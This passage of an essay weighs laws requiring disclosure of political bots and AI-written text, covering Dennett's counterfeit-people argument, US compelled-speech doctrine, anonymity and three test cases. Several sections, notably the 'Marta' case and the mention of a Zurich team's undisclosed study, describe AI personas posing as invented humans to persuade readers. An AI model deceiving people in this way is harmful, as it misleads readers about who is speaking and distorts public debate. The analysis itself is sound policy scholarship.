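| Verifiability | A verifiable origin for political communication | Somebody can confirm that the group really runs the bot |

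Disclosure helps with authenticity and verifiability, but not with non-domination. If a property developer paid for a thousand bots that all named their sponsor, readers would know who was speaking, but the developer could still dominate the discussion. Preventing that requires limits on how much bots may post, which returns the debate to whether and how far bots may take part.

### Counterfeit people

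In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) argued for a much harsher law by comparing counterfeit people to counterfeit money. Societies punish forgery severely because trade depends on trust in money. Democracy similarly depends on the informed consent of the governed, which people cannot give if machines posing as humans manipulate them or make them stop paying attention. He concluded that, now that anyone can make counterfeit people, the law should ban both creating them and "passing along" the results.

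He proposed strict liability for AI companies, so that prosecutors would not have to prove negligence or bad intent, and thought it would be reassuring if executives risked life in prison. Harari has also compared fake people with fake money, and Fortune's *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail for letting AI bots* (2023) reports his call for prison sentences.

Dennett supported mandatory disclosure through a watermark modelled on the EURion Constellation, a pattern on banknotes that stops scanners from copying them. Phones and computers would detect the AI watermark and warn their users. He did not propose banning bots that identify themselves, since these are not counterfeits.

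Schliesser's critical reply, *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), called Dennett's essay alarmist. Dennett's analogy with counterfeit money also has limits, because a forged banknote is worthless once exposed, but a valid argument about zoning remains valid even if a machine wrote it. The analogy works better for personal testimony such as "I'm a nurse and I can't afford to live here," which has value only if the nurse exists.

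The watermark would be harder to apply to text than to money. Central banks control the design of banknotes, but anyone can rephrase a paragraph, and operators can remove safeguards from a downloaded model. Dennett accepted that the system would not be foolproof but hoped it would be too costly for most people to defeat.

### Judging the argument, not the author

Opponents of broad disclosure duties can argue that readers should judge a political argument by whether its claims are true and its inferences sound, neither of which depends on who wrote it. The legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, in a book that Lamo and Calo discuss, make the related argument that free speech protects the benefit to the audience, which people can get from automated speech too.

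Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it if it contains everything they need to assess it, but political arguments seldom do. A reader who sees three studies on rents and new construction cannot tell whether the author left out ten others, and has to judge the selection partly by who made it. That is a good reason to disclose the sponsor and the aim, but a weaker reason to disclose which tool was used to write the text.

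A second objection is that labels invite readers to dismiss sound points. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* notes that a bot label may reduce the impact of the speech it marks, which is "the hope behind these proposals". Since some bots say true and useful things, a label would lead readers to discount good arguments as well as bad ones. It could even get a post removed, because some platforms ban bots.

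In experiments on disclosure, identity labels hardly reduced the persuasiveness of factual policy arguments, which weakens this objection to them. Disclosures of intent and warnings of bias did reduce persuasiveness, so the objection to those is stronger. The results also make it hard for supporters of identity labels to claim both that the labels protect readers from persuasion and that they do not disadvantage honest speakers.

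### Anonymity, evasion and missing labels

The objection from anonymity is that enforcing a bot law could expose anonymous speakers who have done nothing wrong. Somebody must decide whether a suspected account belongs to a person, and people might have to give their names to prove that they are human.

Lamo and Calo illustrate this with an account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician. The politician suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who can investigate only by finding out who runs the account. If it is a human critic, the politician has used a bot law to learn the critic's name. The Knight essay lists others who rely on pseudonyms for safety, such as journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence. It also criticises a rule, dropped from California's bill, that would have given platforms 72 hours to act on each user report. Platforms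 would have found it safest to label or remove any reported account, so people could have used false reports to silence their opponents.

When Lamo and Calo wrote, they knew of no system that could verify that a user was a person without revealing which person. Platforms now have checks that can do this, though some still reduce users' privacy. These checks remove part of the objection, but Lamo and Calo also pointed out that a prosecutor need not accept a platform's word. Verifying that a user is human also doesn't establish who wrote a comment, so a law about AI-written text would still tempt investigators to look at a suspect's private files.

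Another objection is that disclosure laws burden honest operators, since those who intend to deceive have every reason to ignore the law and many are beyond the reach of the courts. The Knight essay acknowledges that California's law probably won't stop foreign actors, but predicts that it will encourage businesses and political campaigns to be open about their bots. A disclosure rule also gives platforms grounds to remove a covert account without showing that its posts are false. The objection is stronger against heavy requirements for declared bots, such as a long approval process, than against a one-line notice.

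Labels could also mislead readers if honest accounts carry them and deceptive ones don't, because people may take a missing label as proof of a human and trust covert accounts more than before. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* warns that labels can encourage false conclusions about unlabelled content. Castellanos and Santos (2026), in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, similarly point out that most online content carries no record of its origin, so a missing record shows very little. Whenever a platform displays a label, it could tell users that the lack of one doesn't prove an account is human. It could instead mark accounts that have passed a human check, but the owner of a personal agent can pass the check for the agent's account, and anonymous users who refused it would look suspicious.

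### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A bot disclosure law makes the person behind an account say something they might prefer not to. Lamo and Calo ask whether that burden is constitutional, using the example of a law that would require every automated account that interacts socially to identify itself.

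They first conclude that the First Amendment probably covers bots. A person creates the bot and uses it as a medium, much as an author uses a pamphlet, and the amendment also protects people's right to receive information. The creator's inability to predict each post makes little difference.

Others disagree. In *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, Lessig (2021) argues that the amendment should not cover sufficiently sophisticated machine speech. Another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that free speech law exists above all to protect people, and that software has at best a weaker claim to that protection.

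AI companies have since taken the question to court. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe how Character.AI, a chatbot company, asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument in May 2025. OpenAI raised the First Amendment in a similar case, and Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado in 2026 that every choice in building Grok is expressive and that Grok's output is protected speech. Stanger and Schneier reject such claims because they believe rights belong to humans, who must answer for the machines they build.

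If these arguments persuaded courts that a bot's output is not protected speech, a label would be easier to defend, but the operator could still object to having to provide one. A disclosure law binds the operator, who is a person or an organisation of people, and American courts limit what the government can make companies say even about ordinary products. One federal appeals court rejected graphic warnings on cigarette packets because it thought the government was using them to tell people how to live instead of to inform them.

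#### The problem of scope

How well a disclosure law would hold up depends on the setting, in Lamo and Calo's analysis:

| Setting | What courts have said about disclosure | Prospects for a bot label |
|---|---|---|
| Selling things | Governments may require factual disclosures reasonably related to preventing deception | Good |
| Election campaigning | Campaign advertisements may have to name who is behind them | Fairly good |
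| Other political argument | A city could not require names and addresses on all handbills | Uncertain, because protecting elections is no longer a sufficient reason |
| Art and entertainment | Speakers may need another way to convey the same message | Poor where the work depends on doubt about who is speaking |

Even in elections, the Supreme Court has not always upheld disclosure requirements. It struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature in 1995 but upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertisements in 2010. A notice saying only "this is a bot" reveals less than either law required, which counts in its favour.

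A law requiring all bots to carry a label treats every subject alike, but it also covers jokes, art and research, where the government has no obvious reason to demand one. A law covering only political bots is better aimed at the harm, but it singles out a subject, so the government can't defend it as a neutral rule about the manner of speaking and has to justify compelling that particular speech.

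Lamo and Calo prefer narrow laws, each tied to a specific harm. The Knight essay calls California's law a possible template because it takes this approach. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on the California law, suggests expanding its commercial part so that it seems less aimed at politics. *Everything Is Not Terminator* accepts that versions of the bill had constitutional flaws but rejects the view that every law regulating bot speech is unconstitutional on its face.

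Lamo and Calo's last concern is that once every bot identifies itself, anyone can filter them all out. A platform might ban them to avoid disputes, and a foreign government might block bots that criticise it. Many users would welcome a filter, judging by how many Bluesky users blocked Attie. Readers who mute bots aren't censoring anyone, unlike a government that uses an American labelling rule to find its critics.

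Lamo and Calo recommend that governments use existing laws first and target particular kinds of bots in particular settings. They also want lawmakers to consider how others might use the labels, and to give people accused of being bots a way to show they are human without losing their anonymity, perhaps with penalties for malicious reports. In a shorter public statement, they suggest that government might do better to hold platforms accountable for doing too little.

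Part of their analysis is out of date. In 2019 they wrote that it was not hard to tell a person from a bot, because bots were poor at conversation. People now often mistake models for humans, so readers need a notice more, and prosecutors would find violations harder to prove.

The First Amendment restrains only governments, so a private company such as Reddit can require labels that Congress perhaps could not, and volunteer moderators can exclude bots from a subreddit entirely. In the EU, the corresponding limit on governments is Article 11 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Yardimci (2025), a doctoral thesis, examines how the AI Act could regulate manipulative political bots without interfering with freedom of expression.

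### Three test cases

The housing bot is a declared account run by a campaign group. "Marta", the invented nurse, is a covert persona. For the third case, suppose a Portuguese tenant in London writes a comment about her rent in Portuguese, has a chatbot translate it into fluent English, checks the translation and posts it herself.

| Position | Housing bot | Marta | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers should know whether they can persuade the speaker | The label is enough | Needs a label | No label needed, since she can change her mind |
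| Nobody should fake a majority | One bot is fine, but a hidden network is not | Wrong if the operator runs other personas too | Fine, as she is one person with one account |
| Someone must answer for the words | The group does | No visible person does | She does |
| Dennett's ban on counterfeits | Legal | Illegal | Legal, but a watermark could trigger a warning |
| Only the argument matters | No label needed | No label needed, though her life story is still false | No label needed |
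| Anonymous speakers need protection | A label need not name the group | The operator may stay unnamed but gains no right to invent a nurse | She should not have to prove who she is |
| The law should target specific harms | Label when it campaigns in an election | Label when she campaigns in an election | No duty |

Marta is the easiest case to judge morally, but not legally. Anonymity protects people who withhold their names, and the operator could have done that without inventing a profession. Yet if Marta were automated and argued about rents outside an election, a narrow law might not require any disclosure. Such laws would leave these accounts largely to platforms and moderators. The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made its study unfeasible, but that at most justifies an exception for research.

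The hard question for the housing bot is how much to disclose beyond the fact that it is AI. Readers need the group's name and aim to judge whether its evidence is selective, and it is reasonable to expect a local campaign in a democracy to give both. A dissident who runs a declared bot against an authoritarian government could safely disclose the automation and the political aim, but giving a name could be dangerous.

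The tenant's case shows why a label on all AI-written text would be too broad. She holds the opinion and can defend it, but "AI-generated" would suggest otherwise. In a discussion under McKee's *Should AI systems have to identify themselves?*, Richard Kennaway considered three cases raised by another commenter. He would require no label for using a grammar checker, "AI-assisted" for an AI rewrite, and "AI-generated" when a person generates four answers and posts the best. The tenant's comment would probably count as AI-assisted, although the help affected only her English. Roy's principle depends instead on whether she understands the comment and accepts responsibility for it.

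Her case changes if a campaign's app writes the comment and thousands of supporters post versions of it under their own names. Kunst and colleagues (2026) call the combination of partisan coordination apps and AI "cyborg propaganda", and argue that it is collapsing the distinction between grassroots activism and automated influence. Every account would pass a human check, and every supporter might sincerely agree with the words. An AI label would show readers that AI had drafted a post, but not that one campaign had organised all of them, which readers would need to know to judge how much independent support the view has.
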